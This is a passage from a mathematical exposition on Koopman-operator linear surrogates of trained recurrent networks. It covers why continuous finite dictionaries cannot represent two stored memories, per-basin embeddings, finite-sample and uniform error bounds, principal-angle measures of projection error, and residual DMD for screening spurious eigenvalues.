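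In fact, an exact finite dictionary of continuous observables must be constant all the way from −0.9575 to 0.9575. Every state between 0 and 0.9575 lies on a trajectory that began arbitrarily close to 0, so step 3 implies that its lifted value also equals Ψ(0). *Learning Bounded Koopman Observables* (Bakker, Ramachandran and Rosenthal, 2020) proves a related continuous-time result: a continuous eigenfunction that grows or decays must be zero along any trajectory that stays bounded both forward and backward in time. Adding more powers of h to the surrogate with observables h and h³, which lost the stored bit at step nine, can therefore reduce its error but never eliminate it.

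The argument extends to larger networks whose states stay in a closed box, such as tanh networks and GRUs. Suppose the basins of two stable fixed points a and b share a boundary point, and take one state in each basin, both very close to that point. The powers of K can enlarge the difference between their lifted values by at most the factor M, and this difference converges to Ψ(a) − Ψ(b). Since the initial difference can be made arbitrarily small, Ψ(a) = Ψ(b).

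### Liftings learned from data

Liu and colleagues studied liftings learned from samples, which have to obey the linear rule only at those samples. They considered continuous liftings with a fixed number of observables that fit every sampled pair exactly, and assumed that the samples eventually come arbitrarily close to every state. For any one lifting that separates two limit sets, if the sampling interval is short enough, no matrix can fit all the sampled pairs exactly after some finite number of samples.

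The conclusion still holds for a network, even though its steps have a fixed length. If a lifting exactly fitted more and more pairs of successive states, continuity would extend the fit to every state, and the discrete-time proof would apply.

The result applies only to perfect fits and gives no lower bound on the error of an approximate one. Liu and colleagues leave the effect of several limit sets on approximation error to future work. Kernel EDMD can fit all its training pairs exactly without contradicting the result, because its number of observables grows with the number of pairs.

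### Observables that jump

An exact surrogate is possible if the dictionary can include discontinuous functions. For the one-neuron network, the constant 1 and the sign of h are both eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1, so they form a closed dictionary for which K is the identity matrix. In a network with several basins, the indicator function of each basin (1 inside it and 0 elsewhere) is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, because no update moves a state into or out of a basin.

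Bakker and colleagues show that if an observable never changes along trajectories and is continuous at a stable fixed point, it is constant on that point's whole basin. If it has different values at two such points, it must be discontinuous somewhere.

A dictionary of smooth functions can only approximate the jump at a basin boundary with a gradual change. Williams and colleagues tested such a dictionary on the Duffing oscillator, using 10,000 pairs of states and 1,000 radial basis functions plus the constant. In continuous time, the indicator function of a basin has eigenvalue 0, but they obtained about −0.001 (a figure caption gives 0.048). At −0.001, the surrogate's record of the basin halves in about 700 time units, whereas the oscillator stays in its basin forever. The computed eigenfunction still separated the basins well. With its mean value as the threshold, it put only 46 of the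 10,000 points in the wrong basin, all of them close to the boundary. *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation* (2026) reports that EDMD with polynomials up to degree three or six failed to recover the basins of a Duffing system, while a neural network trained to find the dominant eigenfunctions recovered them qualitatively.

Indicator functions also work poorly in models where the input enters additively. An input of 3 changes a stored −1 to +1 but leaves a stored +1 unchanged, so the sign changes by 2 in one case and 0 in the other, and a term that depends only on the input cannot produce both changes. The limitation is stronger in continuous time, where Bakker and colleagues prove that bounded input terms cannot move such a linear model from one basin to another.

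### A ramp instead of a jump

A continuous observable can come close to the sign function. For the one-neuron network, one such observable φ is 0 at a small positive state, rises by 1/n at each step of the trajectory from there, and stays at 1 after n steps. Interpolation gives its values between these states, and φ(−x) = −φ(x) gives its values at negative states. With n = 10, φ starts rising at a state of about 0.0016 and reaches 1 at 0.854.

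A surrogate that treats φ as an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 predicts that φ never changes. Its one-step residual is at most 1/n at every state, or 0.001 for n = 1,000. But along a trajectory that starts at the foot of the ramp, φ rises from 0 to 1 while the surrogate keeps predicting 0. The n small residuals add up to an error of 1, which is the full difference in φ between the threshold and the memory.

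A longer ramp spreads the same total error over more steps. It also has to begin much closer to the threshold, because states near 0 roughly double at each step. For n = 100, it begins at about 10⁻³⁰. Few sampled states would land there, so a test on random states would hardly reveal the problem. This is one reason bounds on a surrogate's error have to account for the number of steps.

### One surrogate per basin

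The obstruction does not apply within a single basin. Kvalheim and Arathoon prove that the whole basin of a stable fixed point always has a continuous one-to-one linear embedding, possibly with more dimensions than the state. The lifted values must go to infinity as the state approaches the basin's boundary.

The equation dx/dt = x − x³ shows both properties. Liu and colleagues use the observable y = 1/x² − 1, which obeys dy/dt = −2y exactly. It is zero at the memories x = ±1 and infinite at the threshold x = 0. Adding the sign of x gives a closed dictionary of two observables that determines the state, since

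x = sign(x) / √(1 + y).

If we start from x = 0.1, y is 99. After half a time unit, y has shrunk by the factor e⁻¹ to 36.4, which gives x = 0.163, the correct value. This is an exact linear surrogate of a system with two memories. It exists because removing the threshold splits the line of states into two halves, and the sign is continuous on each. The surrogate is hard to fit, though, because for states spread uniformly around 0 the average of y² is infinite, so the matrix G of EDMD does not converge however many samples we take.

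Up to its sign, y is also the growing eigenfunction x/√|1 − x²| raised to the power −2. Raising a function to a negative power swaps its zeros and infinities. Monfared, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities*, use such powers to match eigenfunctions computed around neighbouring fixed points and to continue them past the singularities. This gives a consistent description of several basins from local data, but the infinities remain.

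In a network, one can compute a decaying eigenfunction close to the stable fixed point and extend it through the rule

φ(h) = φ(h(t)) / λᵗ,

where t is large enough for h(t) to be near the fixed point. Netto, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Locally, Extend Globally*, extend an eigenfunction of a small power-system model to its whole basin in this way. In the one-neuron network λ is about 0.17, and halving a small starting state adds about one step before it settles. Each halving therefore multiplies φ by about 6, along with any error in the local estimate.

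Williams and colleagues sorted data from the Duffing oscillator with the blurred indicator, then fitted a separate surrogate to each of its two basins. The leading eigenvalues were −0.237 + 1.387i and −0.24 + 1.35i, compared with a true value of −0.25 + 1.392i for both. The eigenfunctions had visible errors near the edges of the basins. Multiplying every observable by the indicator of its basin merges such surrogates into a single matrix. This matrix has one block per basin and no entries linking the blocks, so a single surrogate with jumps is equivalent to several separate surrogates.

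Either way, the analyst needs to know the basins. Running the trained network from a state until it settles shows which basin that state is in, but this becomes slow near a boundary. Dabholkar and Barak instead trained a second neural network to approximate a Koopman eigenfunction that grows along trajectories and is zero on the boundary. They tested this method on a 64-unit recurrent network that stored one bit. To find where the basin changed, they ran the recurrent network from 100 points along random curves between the two memories. The zeros of the learned eigenfunction agreed closely with these crossings.

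Multiplying a growing eigenfunction by an indicator function can give another eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue. This new eigenfunction is zero throughout some basins, so it no longer marks the boundary. To discourage this, Dabholkar and Barak added a penalty that favours functions that take both positive and negative values. They do not guarantee that a small error in the eigenfunction means a small error in the boundary's position.

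A network can also have too many basins to give each its own surrogate. One that stores 20 independent bits has about a million stable fixed points.

### Cycles and lines of fixed points

A linear surrogate can represent some attractors other than fixed points. Liu and colleagues give a two-variable system with an unstable fixed point at the origin and a stable cycle on the unit circle. If r is the distance from the origin, the observables x₁/r, x₂/r and 1/r² − 1 evolve linearly, with the first two rotating at constant speed and the last decaying. The embedding is undefined at the origin and one-to-one everywhere else. A region that includes the origin has two limit sets, so by the theorem every continuous observable in a closed finite dictionary must be constant along the cycle. In a network with many units, removing one point is usually not enough, and one has to restrict the surrogate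 to the cycle's basin.

Kvalheim and Arathoon show that the basin of a stable cycle has a continuous one-to-one linear embedding exactly when one can continuously assign each state a point on the cycle that it eventually moves in step with. Cycles that attract nearby states exponentially fast satisfy this condition. It fails in the paper's counterexample, where states approach the cycle so slowly that their timing relative to any point on it drifts without limit.

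The theorem of Liu and colleagues does not apply to line attractors, because they contain uncountably many limit sets, one for each point. For example, the map that keeps h₁ and halves h₂ is linear and has a line of fixed points. More generally, if a closed and bounded set of fixed points attracts every state in the region, the conditions of Kvalheim and Arathoon reduce to the requirement that the point where a trajectory comes to rest depend continuously on where it started. A network that keeps a running tally on a line attractor meeting this condition is therefore easier to represent with a linear surrogate than one that stores a single bit.

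In trained networks, however, the points on the line are usually only approximately fixed, as in the sentiment network of Maheswaranathan and colleagues. If the state drifts slowly along the line to one of a few isolated fixed points, the network has several separate memories, and no exact continuous surrogate can distinguish them. But the drift may be so slow that a surrogate with an eigenvalue close to 1 stays accurate for the length of a review.

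## How far can the surrogate's predictions be from the network's?

A surrogate has a finite dictionary, finitely many samples and finite-precision arithmetic, which cause what Conradie and colleagues call projection error, estimation error and numerical error, respectively. Adding samples reduces only the estimation error, so the projection error remains until the dictionary changes.

The one-neuron network h → tanh(2h) illustrates the size of these errors. With h as the only observable and states uniform on [−1, 1], fitting to unlimited data gives K ≈ 1.23. The one-step prediction then has a root-mean-square error of 0.13 and a maximum error of 0.26, at h = ±1, and all of this is projection error. With M random samples, the fitted K varies around its limit with a standard deviation of about 0.25/√M, which is 0.025 for 100 samples and 0.0025 for 10,000.

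Numerical error is negligible here, but it grows when the observables are nearly linearly dependent, because solving for K then magnifies rounding errors. *Finite-Data Error Bounds for Approximating the Koopman Operator* (Fassler, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that with a dictionary of monomials that grew with the data, the fit became unstable near 4,000 samples, when the dictionary had only about 21 functions. The fit stayed stable with Legendre polynomials, which span the same functions but are orthogonal.

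Because a trained network's update map is known, the analyst can compute the one-step residual at any state, whatever its cause. Separating the causes is still useful because it shows whether to collect more samples or change the dictionary.

### Bounds on the average error

Most finite-data bounds compare the fitted K with K∞, the matrix that the same dictionary would give with unlimited data. They therefore cover estimation error only. Strässer and colleagues report that Nüske and colleagues proved the first such bound for stochastic differential equations in 2023. For a dictionary of N observables, it guarantees

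‖K − K∞‖ ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ,

provided that the number of samples M is of order N²/(δε²). The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

In *Variance representations and convergence rates for data-driven approximations of Koopman operators*, Philipp, Schaller and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to discrete-time systems, including deterministic ones such as a trained network. For independent samples they prove that

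probability of ‖K − K∞‖ > ε is at most c₁ exp(−c₂Mε²),

with constants that depend on the dictionary and the system. The accuracy still improves only as 1/√M, but confidence is much cheaper. Lowering the failure probability from 1% to one in a million takes 10,000 times as many samples under the older bound. Under the newer one it takes at most three times as many, if c₁ is at least 1.

The assumption of independent samples is easy to meet with a trained network. A second assumption, that the update does not concentrate probability too much, is harder to meet. There must be a constant L such that the next state is at most L² times as likely as the current state to lie in any given set. For the one-neuron network with uniformly distributed states, L² is about 7.1. But a ReLU network can send a whole region to states where some coordinate is exactly zero. When it does, no finite L exists, because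 those states have probability zero under any smooth sampling distribution. A tanh network also has no finite L if its recurrent matrix W is not invertible.

This failure matters less when the dictionary is a finite set of bounded, continuous observables. The assumption makes the Koopman operator well defined on all square-integrable functions, but such a dictionary needs only the averages in G and A, which exist for any continuous update map. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of bounded random numbers, applies to these averages. In a 256-unit tanh network with the raw state as dictionary, every product being averaged lies between −1 and 1. With about 526,000 independent pairs, the chance that any entry of either matrix is more than 0.01 from its limit is at most one in a million.

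This does not yet bound the error in K, because computing K requires inverting G. Entry errors of 0.01 in a 256 × 256 matrix can add up to a matrix error of 2.56, which could make the estimated G singular, since the true G's eigenvalues are all 1/3 if the coordinates are independent and uniform. Ruling out a singular G with this simple argument takes about 31 million pairs, which is still feasible for a network.

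Fassler and colleagues show what the error depends on. Their first theorem assumes independent samples, an orthonormal dictionary and a known limit on the size of the predictions. Once M exceeds a threshold that grows with the dictionary, the expected squared error of K is at most a small remainder plus

(1/M) × (size of the dictionary functions) × (size of the squared projection error),

up to a constant close to 1. The less the dictionary misses, the fewer samples the fit needs. For the one-neuron network with the observable h, the main term limits the root-mean-square error of K to about 0.30/√M, close to the actual 0.25/√M.

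They tested the rate on a chaotic map, a random version of it and a three-variable flow, with the number of samples M ranging from 100 to 100,000. The error fell as 1/√M in every case, even for dictionaries that were not orthonormal. The tests measured only estimation error, because the reference was a fit with the same dictionary and ten million samples.

### When the projection error shrinks quickly

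A second theorem by Fassler and colleagues covers projection and estimation error together. If a dictionary of Legendre or Chebyshev polynomials grows almost in proportion to the number of samples M, the mean-square error of the one-step prediction falls faster than any inverse power of M. This requires the next value of each predicted observable to be an analytic function of the current state, meaning that it extends smoothly to complex states near the real ones.

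A tanh network meets this condition for polynomial observables. In the one-neuron network, tanh(2h) is analytic up to ±0.785i, where it becomes infinite. By standard approximation theory, the best polynomial's error therefore shrinks by a factor of about 2.06 per degree, or 4.2 for every two degrees. This agrees with the drop in error from 0.13 to 0.03 when h³ was added to the dictionary. A ReLU network has kinks, so the theorem does not apply, and the error of a polynomial fit falls more slowly, as a power of the degree.

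The theorem's guarantee is weaker for large networks. It shows that a suitable set of polynomials exists but doesn't identify it, and its constant depends on how far into the complex numbers the network's update stays analytic. Larger weights and more units reduce that distance by bringing the update's singularities closer to the real domain.

It also bounds the error of a single step for a fixed list of predicted observables. To take a second step, the surrogate must predict every function in its growing dictionary. A surrogate can therefore become extremely accurate over one step without representing two memories correctly. No finite dictionary of continuous observables can represent two memories exactly.

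### Kernel bounds in mean square

Kernel EDMD needs its own analysis because its dictionary grows with the data. The bounds concern the space H of weighted sums of the kernel functions k(·, h) and their limits, and they assume that the Koopman operator maps H into itself. This assumption rules out the popular Gaussian kernel for any nonlinear network because, according to a result that Strässer and colleagues cite, the Koopman operator is bounded on that kernel's H only if the dynamics are affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Matérn and Wendland kernels, whose functions have only a limited number of derivatives, avoid this problem when F is smooth enough.

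Olguín, Osses and Ramírez (2025), in *Improved error bounds for Koopman operator and reconstructed trajectories approximations*, restate an earlier kernel bound from Philipp's group. Per unit of the observable's norm in H, the mean-square error is at most

√λ(M+1) × ‖𝒦‖ + c(M) × ε.

The numbers λ are the eigenvalues, in decreasing order, of an infinite-dimensional counterpart of G. The first term is the projection error, which vanishes as M grows. The second is the estimation error, in which ε is the sampling error in the averages. Its factor c(M) involves dividing by λ(M) and by the gaps between successive eigenvalues, so c(M) can grow very quickly with M, and the first M + 1 eigenvalues must all be different.

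Olguín and colleagues aim to remove both drawbacks. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least (1 − δ)²,

‖𝒦 − fitted operator‖ ≤ C/√M,

C = (2/c + √κ/c²) × √(8κ ln(2/δ)),

where κ is the largest value of the kernel. The constant c is supposed to be a positive number such that the counterpart of G never shrinks a function in H by more than the factor c.

No positive c exists when H has infinitely many dimensions. As the paper notes, the eigenvalues λ approach zero, so some eigenfunctions shrink by more than any given factor. With c = 0 the bound is infinite. A polynomial kernel has a finite-dimensional H and can have a positive c, but then requiring 𝒦 to map H into itself means that the dictionary is exactly closed under 𝒦. The argument therefore does not establish the 1/√M rate for the kernels it was meant for, although the paper's simulations showed errors falling at least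 that fast.

The next state must also be random, with a smooth probability density. This assumption excludes trained networks anyway, because a network with a fixed input has exactly one next state.

### Bounds that hold at every state

All the bounds so far average over a distribution of states. Mezić and colleagues outline a kernel bound by Köhne and colleagues that is uniform. For samples h₁ to h_M in a region, the fill distance is the largest distance from any state in the region to its nearest sample. With a Wendland kernel of smoothness k, the prediction error at every state is at most

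(C₁ d₁^(k+1/2) + C₂ d₂^(k+1/2)) × (norm of the observable in H),

where d₁ is the fill distance of the samples' successors and d₂ that of the samples themselves. The bound covers projection and estimation error together and involves no probability.

For a state with n coordinates, the bound requires F to have bounded derivatives up to an order above (n + 1)/2 + k. Tanh networks, GRUs and LSTMs have derivatives of every order, while ReLU networks lack even a continuous first derivative. With 256 units and k = 1, F needs 130 bounded derivatives, and the constants in the bound depend on the size of those derivatives. The 131st derivative of tanh at zero is about 10¹⁹⁶. Even a tanh network can fail the condition if W is singular, because the network then maps states onto a lower-dimensional surface, and an observable loses some smoothness when restricted to such a surface.

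The fill distance is a worse obstacle. Balls centred on the samples, with the fill distance as radius, must cover the whole region, so their total volume must be at least the region's. This gives a minimum number of samples, which the table lists for the box in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1.

| Units | Derivatives needed (k = 1) | Minimum samples, fill distance 0.1 | Minimum samples, fill distance 1 | Increase in samples to halve the bound |
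|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 128 | 2 | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 7 | 4 × 10¹² | 402 | 102 times |
| 256 | 130 | 10⁴⁸⁵ | 10²²⁹ | 2 × 10⁵¹ times |

Two units are easy, ten are already out of reach at the finer distance, and 256 are hopeless at either.

A simpler uniform bound does not need the derivatives. If the residual changes by at most L_r per unit of distance, then at every state it is at most the largest residual among the samples plus L_r times the fill distance. For the one-neuron network with K = 1.23, L_r is 1.09, computed from the weight and K. With 101 evenly spaced samples, every state lies within 0.01 of a sample, so the error is at most 0.262 + 0.011 = 0.273 everywhere, compared with a true maximum of 0.262. The bound also works for ReLU networks and has no unknown constants, but the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of units.

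### What a low-dimensional set of states gives up

The states of a trained network often stay near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the network has units. The number of samples needed to cover that surface depends on the surface's dimension. If the visited states lie on a two-dimensional sheet, a few hundred or a few thousand samples may be enough, even in a 256-unit network.

The bound then does not apply to states off the sheet. An unusual input or a deliberate perturbation can push the network there, and safety properties often concern these cases. In the one-neuron network, for example, two samples cover the two settled states with fill distance zero, yet the surrogate fitted to them is wrong almost everywhere else.

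One must also show that the network's states stay on the sheet. Principal components that capture 99% of the variance do not show this, because the remaining 1% still moves states off the sheet. If states can be up to a distance η from the sheet, the residual bound grows by L_r × η. If the network amplifies displacements away from the sheet, η grows from step to step.

### Measuring what the dictionary misses

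Conradie and colleagues estimate the projection error from the same pairs of states used to compute K, rather than bounding it in advance. They compare V, the span of the dictionary, with 𝒦V, the set of functions obtained by evaluating each function in V at the next state. If the dictionary closes, 𝒦V lies inside V. Otherwise, some functions in 𝒦V lie outside V, at an angle to it.

Principal angles describe this tilt. The first is the smallest angle between any function in V and any function in 𝒦V. The cosine of the angle between two functions is their average product after each is scaled to unit size. Each later angle is the smallest among functions perpendicular to all the earlier pairs. Computing the angles requires G, A and a third matrix containing the average products of the observables' next values with one another.

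With the single observable h, V is the line spanned by h, and 𝒦V is the line spanned by tanh(2h). For states distributed uniformly on [−1, 1], the angle between the lines is about 10.5 degrees. The sine of this angle, 0.18, equals the surrogate's relative error, which is its root-mean-square error of 0.13 divided by 0.72, the root-mean-square size of tanh(2h).

The largest angle determines the worst case. Mezić and colleagues describe a measure by Haseli and Cortés called invariance proximity, defined as the largest value of

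‖𝒦g − predicted 𝒦g‖ / ‖𝒦g‖

over all functions g in the span of the dictionary. Haseli and Cortés proved that it equals the sine of the largest principal angle. It does not change when one rewrites the dictionary in another basis, whereas the training error can.

Adding h³ to the one-neuron dictionary reduces the error in h itself but raises the invariance proximity from 0.18 to 0.56. The two principal angles are about half a degree and 34 degrees, so one combination of h and h³ evolves almost linearly, while another has more than half of its next value outside the dictionary's span. Repeated multiplication by K mixes the two combinations, which helps explain why this surrogate loses the stored bit despite its good one-step prediction.

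Fitting a second surrogate backwards in time gives the invariance proximity on the samples. For the single observable h, the forward factor is 1.226 and the backward factor is 0.789. Their product is 0.967, whereas a closed dictionary would give 1, and the square root of the shortfall is again 0.18. For larger dictionaries, the proximity is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of I − K × (backward K). The result is meaningful only with many more samples than observables, because a dictionary as large as the data set can fit every sample pair exactly in both directions, giving a proximity of zero regardless of how the network behaves elsewhere.

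The smaller angles help in choosing which observables to keep. Conradie and colleagues used 1,000 pairs from a Duffing oscillator and 100 products of Chebyshev polynomials, and found that about 60 of the principal angles were small. Functions with angles below roughly 0.01 radians had much lower one-step errors than the rest. A surrogate restricted to these functions predicted better over short times than one that kept the same number of leading singular directions, but the two did about equally well over longer times.

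### From one step to many

Let P be the projection of a function onto V, and let Q be the part that lies outside. Conradie and colleagues prove that after t steps the mean-square error in predicting an observable g from V is at most

‖Q𝒦ᵗg‖ + ‖P𝒦‖ × ‖Q𝒦ᵗ⁻¹g‖ + … + ‖(P𝒦)ᵗ⁻¹‖ × ‖Q𝒦g‖.

Each term is the part of g's true future that falls outside the dictionary at one step, multiplied by the most that later steps can magnify it. The bound covers projection error. It is exact for some systems, so no general formula can improve on it without further assumptions.

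Each snapshot pair covers only one step, so the data do not give 𝒦²g, 𝒦³g and later terms directly. Conradie and colleagues substitute the surrogate's own predictions for all but the last step and estimate the magnification factors from K. This makes the formula computable, but the result can fall below the true error, as it sometimes did for the Duffing oscillator. The one-step value is exact up to sampling error, but the values for more steps are only estimates of a bound.

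One test of the method used a simulated cavity flow with 144,000 variables. The first 200 pairs of successive states from a single trajectory supplied a DMD basis, and the next 1,000 supplied the matrices for the error bound. The computed bound held, but it was more than 10 times the true error. Replacing the worst-case magnification factors with averages over random functions gave an estimate that stayed close to the true error throughout, but this estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

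Much of this analysis is unnecessary for a trained network, because one can run the network and measure the error directly. For example, one can find the average error after 50 steps by running the network for 50 steps from fresh random states and comparing the results with the surrogate's predictions. The formula is useful for explaining where the error comes from. Angles and residuals also help in choosing a dictionary, and the next step is to compute a separate residual for each eigenvalue.

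### A uniform bound over many steps

A guarantee for every starting state follows from a short calculation. Let r(t) be the one-step residual at the network's true state h(t), so that

Ψ(h(t+1)) = Ψ(h(t))K + r(t).

Applying this twice gives

Ψ(h(2)) = Ψ(h(0))K² + r(0)K + r(1).

Each further step multiplies the old residuals by K and adds a new one. If every residual along the way has length at most ε, then

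‖Ψ(h(t)) − Ψ(h(0))Kᵗ‖ ≤ ε × (1 + ‖K‖ + ‖K²‖ + … + ‖Kᵗ⁻¹‖).

The left side is the distance between the network's lifted state and the surrogate's prediction. Since ‖Kʲ‖ is at most ‖K‖ʲ, the norm of K alone gives a bound. The table shows this bound for ε = 0.01.

| Norm of K | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 0.126 | 26 | 3 × 10²⁰ |

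With a norm of 0.9, earlier errors shrink at each step and the total error never exceeds 0.1. The errors add up when the norm is 1, and their total can equal the bound, as it does for the one-neuron network's ramp-shaped observable with a 100-step ramp.

Eigenvalues cannot replace the norms here. The matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9) has 0.9 as its only eigenvalue, but its powers grow before they shrink. Their norms sum to a little over 500, so the bound for ε = 0.01 levels off at about 5, instead of the 0.1 obtained by using powers of 0.9 in place of the norms. The powers of K can also decay quickly even when the norm of K is above 1. The norms of the powers themselves are therefore worth computing.

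The calculation proves an error bound for one surrogate of the one-neuron network, next h ≈ 0.60 + 0.39h, on states from 0.5 to 1, where its residual is at most 0.034. The dictionary's constant function has no residual, so only the factor 0.39 affects how errors accumulate, and the total error never exceeds 0.034/(1 − 0.39), or about 0.056. The surrogate and the network settle 0.026 apart.

The residual bound holds only for states between 0.5 and 1, so the proof also requires the network's state to stay in this range. From any start in the range, the surrogate's later predictions are at least 0.795. As long as the network's state has stayed in the range so far, its next state is therefore at least 0.739, and tanh keeps it below 1, so by induction the state never leaves the range.

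### No small error across two memories

No surrogate of this kind can do as well on the whole interval from −1 to 1. Suppose a surrogate with finitely many continuous observables predicts h to within η at every step, from every starting state. Its predictions then stay bounded and, as in the proof for exact surrogates, two starting states that are close enough have nearly equal predictions at every step. If the two states lie on opposite sides of 0, at least one prediction must eventually be off by nearly 0.9575. So η is at least 0.9575, which is also the long-run error of always predicting zero.

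The same reasoning applies to any network with bounded states and two stable fixed points whose basins share a boundary point. The worst long-run error in predicting the state is at least half the distance between the two fixed points, however large the dictionary and however small the one-step residual. This result does not cover surrogates that use re-projection or observables that are discontinuous at the boundary. For the surrogates it does cover, a uniform error bound over unlimited time is useful only if it is restricted to one basin.

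### Which bounds could enter a proof?

A mean-square bound allows large errors on a small part of the distribution. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, up to 1% of the sampled distribution can still have errors of 0.1 or more. This may be acceptable for a statement about typical behavior, but a safety proof has to cover that 1% too. The distribution also changes as the network runs. In the one-neuron network, initially uniform states concentrate near ±0.9575, so an average over the starting distribution soon gives too little weight to states near those values.

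The bound of Köhne and colleagues covers every state. Using it in a proof requires numerical values for C₁ and C₂, a bound on the observable's norm in H, and enough samples to cover the region. The sampling requirement is the first to fail for networks of practical size.

The remaining step is to bound the residual of the fitted K over a whole region, using the network's known weights. The bound based on L_r does this in a few dimensions, and a neural-network verifier can do it without covering the region with samples. The sum of the norms of Kʲ then extends the result to many steps. Because this proof treats K as a given matrix, it doesn't need to separate projection error from estimation error. It must still account for rounding in the computed residuals and powers, for example by using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it.

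## Which of the surrogate's eigenvalues belong to the network?

A surrogate can predict well and still have the wrong eigenvalues. As the dictionary grows until it can approximate every observable, with unlimited data at each size, the one-step prediction of any fixed observable converges in mean square to the true next value. But each eigenvalue of K depends on how K acts on the corresponding eigenvector, which changes as the dictionary grows. In their introductory guide, Colbrook and colleagues explain that when the states are spread continuously, no sequence of finite matrices approximates 𝒦 uniformly, so the error cannot shrink for all observables at once. Every dictionary leaves some observables badly predicted, and the eigenvectors of K may be among them.

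The eigenvalues of 𝒦 belong to a larger set, its spectrum, which contains every number λ for which 𝒦 − λ has no bounded inverse. For a matrix, the spectrum contains only the eigenvalues. The spectrum of 𝒦 can also contain numbers λ that have only approximate eigenfunctions, meaning observables φ of norm 1 that make ‖𝒦φ − λφ‖ arbitrarily small but never zero. These numbers and the eigenvalues together form the approximate point spectrum. The distinction matters for chaotic systems, some of which have no eigenvalue except 1.

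### A network whose surrogate has only the eigenvalue zero

Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024), in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, use the map that doubles an angle to show how badly EDMD can fail. The same thing happens in the tent map, which two ReLU neurons can compute:

F(h) = 2 ReLU(h) − 4 ReLU(h − ½), for h between 0 and 1.

The map doubles the state h when h is at most ½ and folds it back when h is larger. The fold does not affect the cosine observables cⱼ(h) = cos(jπh), so the value of cⱼ at the next step is exactly the current value of c₂ⱼ.

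We now fit a surrogate with the dictionary c₁, c₂, c₄, c₈ to states spread uniformly over [0, 1]. The next values of c₁, c₂ and c₄ are c₂, c₄ and c₈, which the surrogate reproduces exactly. The next value of c₈ is c₁₆, which is uncorrelated with all four observables, so least squares predicts zero. The matrix K therefore maps each observable to the next and the last to zero. This means K⁴ = 0, so the only eigenvalue of K is 0. With N cosines instead of four, the surrogate predicts c₁ perfectly for N − 1 steps, and its only eigenvalue is still 0.

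The true operator is very different. The tent map preserves the uniform distribution, so 𝒦 leaves the mean-square size of every observable unchanged. No observable nearly vanishes after one step, which means that 0 has no approximate eigenfunction. But every λ on the unit circle has them. The sum

c₁ + λ⁻¹c₂ + λ⁻²c₄ + …

with n terms satisfies the eigenvalue equation up to a relative error of √(2/n). The surrogate misses all of these numbers.

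The number 0 does belong to the full spectrum of the tent map, but for a different reason. 𝒦 maps no observable to c₁, so it has no inverse. For an invertible map that preserves its distribution, the whole spectrum lies on the unit circle, so an eigenvalue of 0 is spurious. Colbrook and colleagues note that the same argument extends to such maps.

### Residual DMD

Colbrook and Townsend (2021), in *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems*, introduced a test for individual eigenvalues called residual DMD. It uses the same pairs of states as EDMD and has four steps:

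1. Compute G and A as in EDMD, along with a third matrix, L = (1/M) Σₘ Ψ(h′ₘ)ᵀΨ(h′ₘ), which contains the average products of the observables' next values.
2. Solve Av = λGv. Each solution gives a candidate eigenvalue λ and a candidate eigenfunction φ(h) = Ψ(h)v.
3. Compute the residual of each candidate pair.
4. Discard every pair whose residual exceeds a chosen tolerance ε.

For real-valued observables, the residual is the square root of

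res² = v\*(L − λA\* − λ̄A + |λ|²G)v / (v\*Gv),

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The numerator is the average of |φ(h′) − λφ(h)|² over the samples, and the denominator is the average of |φ(h)|². For an eigenpair of K, the formula reduces to

res² = (v\*Lv)/(v\*Gv) − |λ|²,

which is the measured growth in the mean square of φ minus the growth that λ predicts. In the tent map, c₈ keeps its size while the eigenvalue 0 predicts that it vanishes, so the residual is 1.

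The comparison has to use the true next values, because Kv − λv is zero for every eigenvector v of K, spurious or not. Colbrook and Townsend emphasize that residuals computed against the fitted matrix cannot bound errors in the spectrum of 𝒦.

Residuals can rise while prediction errors fall, as in the one-neuron network h → tanh(2h). For states uniform on [−1, 1] and the single observable h, the three matrices reduce to the numbers 0.333, 0.409 and 0.518, which give an eigenvalue of 1.23 with a residual of 0.23. Adding h³ as a second observable reduces the one-step error in h from 0.13 to 0.03, but the new eigenvalues, 0.97 ± 0.30i, each have a residual of 0.29. The eigenpairs of both surrogates would fail a residual tolerance of 0.1.

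The discarding rule can remove most of the eigenvalues EDMD produces. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko used residuals to analyze satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021 and found 17 reliable eigenvalues among many spurious ones. Forecasts that used only components with small residuals were more accurate than DMD forecasts that used every component, especially over long periods. The better forecasts are indirect evidence that the rule keeps the right components, since nobody knows the true spectrum of sea ice.

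### What a small residual guarantees

Suppose φ has size 1 and residual ε. The error after n steps is a sum of n terms:

𝒦ⁿφ − λⁿφ = Σⱼ λⁿ⁻¹⁻ʲ 𝒦ʲ(𝒦φ − λφ), with j running from 0 to n − 1.

The size of an observable is its root mean square over the distribution of sampled states. If 𝒦 never increases this size and |λ| is at most 1, each term has size at most ε, so the total error after n steps is at most nε. If |λ| is below 1, the total error also never exceeds ε/(1 − |λ|). A residual of 0.001 therefore guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 after 100 steps, but it does not bound the error at any single starting state.

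The condition on 𝒦 holds if the network preserves the sampling distribution, as it does when the samples describe its settled behavior. It fails for the one-neuron network with uniform states. That network maps many states into small intervals around ±0.9575, where an observable may be large, so one step can multiply the observable's root mean square by up to 2.66, and nine steps can multiply it by more than 3,000. A residual of 0.001 then guarantees very little after ten steps. A distribution that the network preserves gives a strong guarantee, but only about settled states. Sampling more broadly also covers the approach to those states, but the guarantee then weakens quickly as the number of steps grows.

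Even in the favorable case, the residual must be very small to support a claim about long memory. For a claim about 800 steps, like the one made for the sentiment network, the residual would have to be about 0.0001 to keep the error below 0.1.

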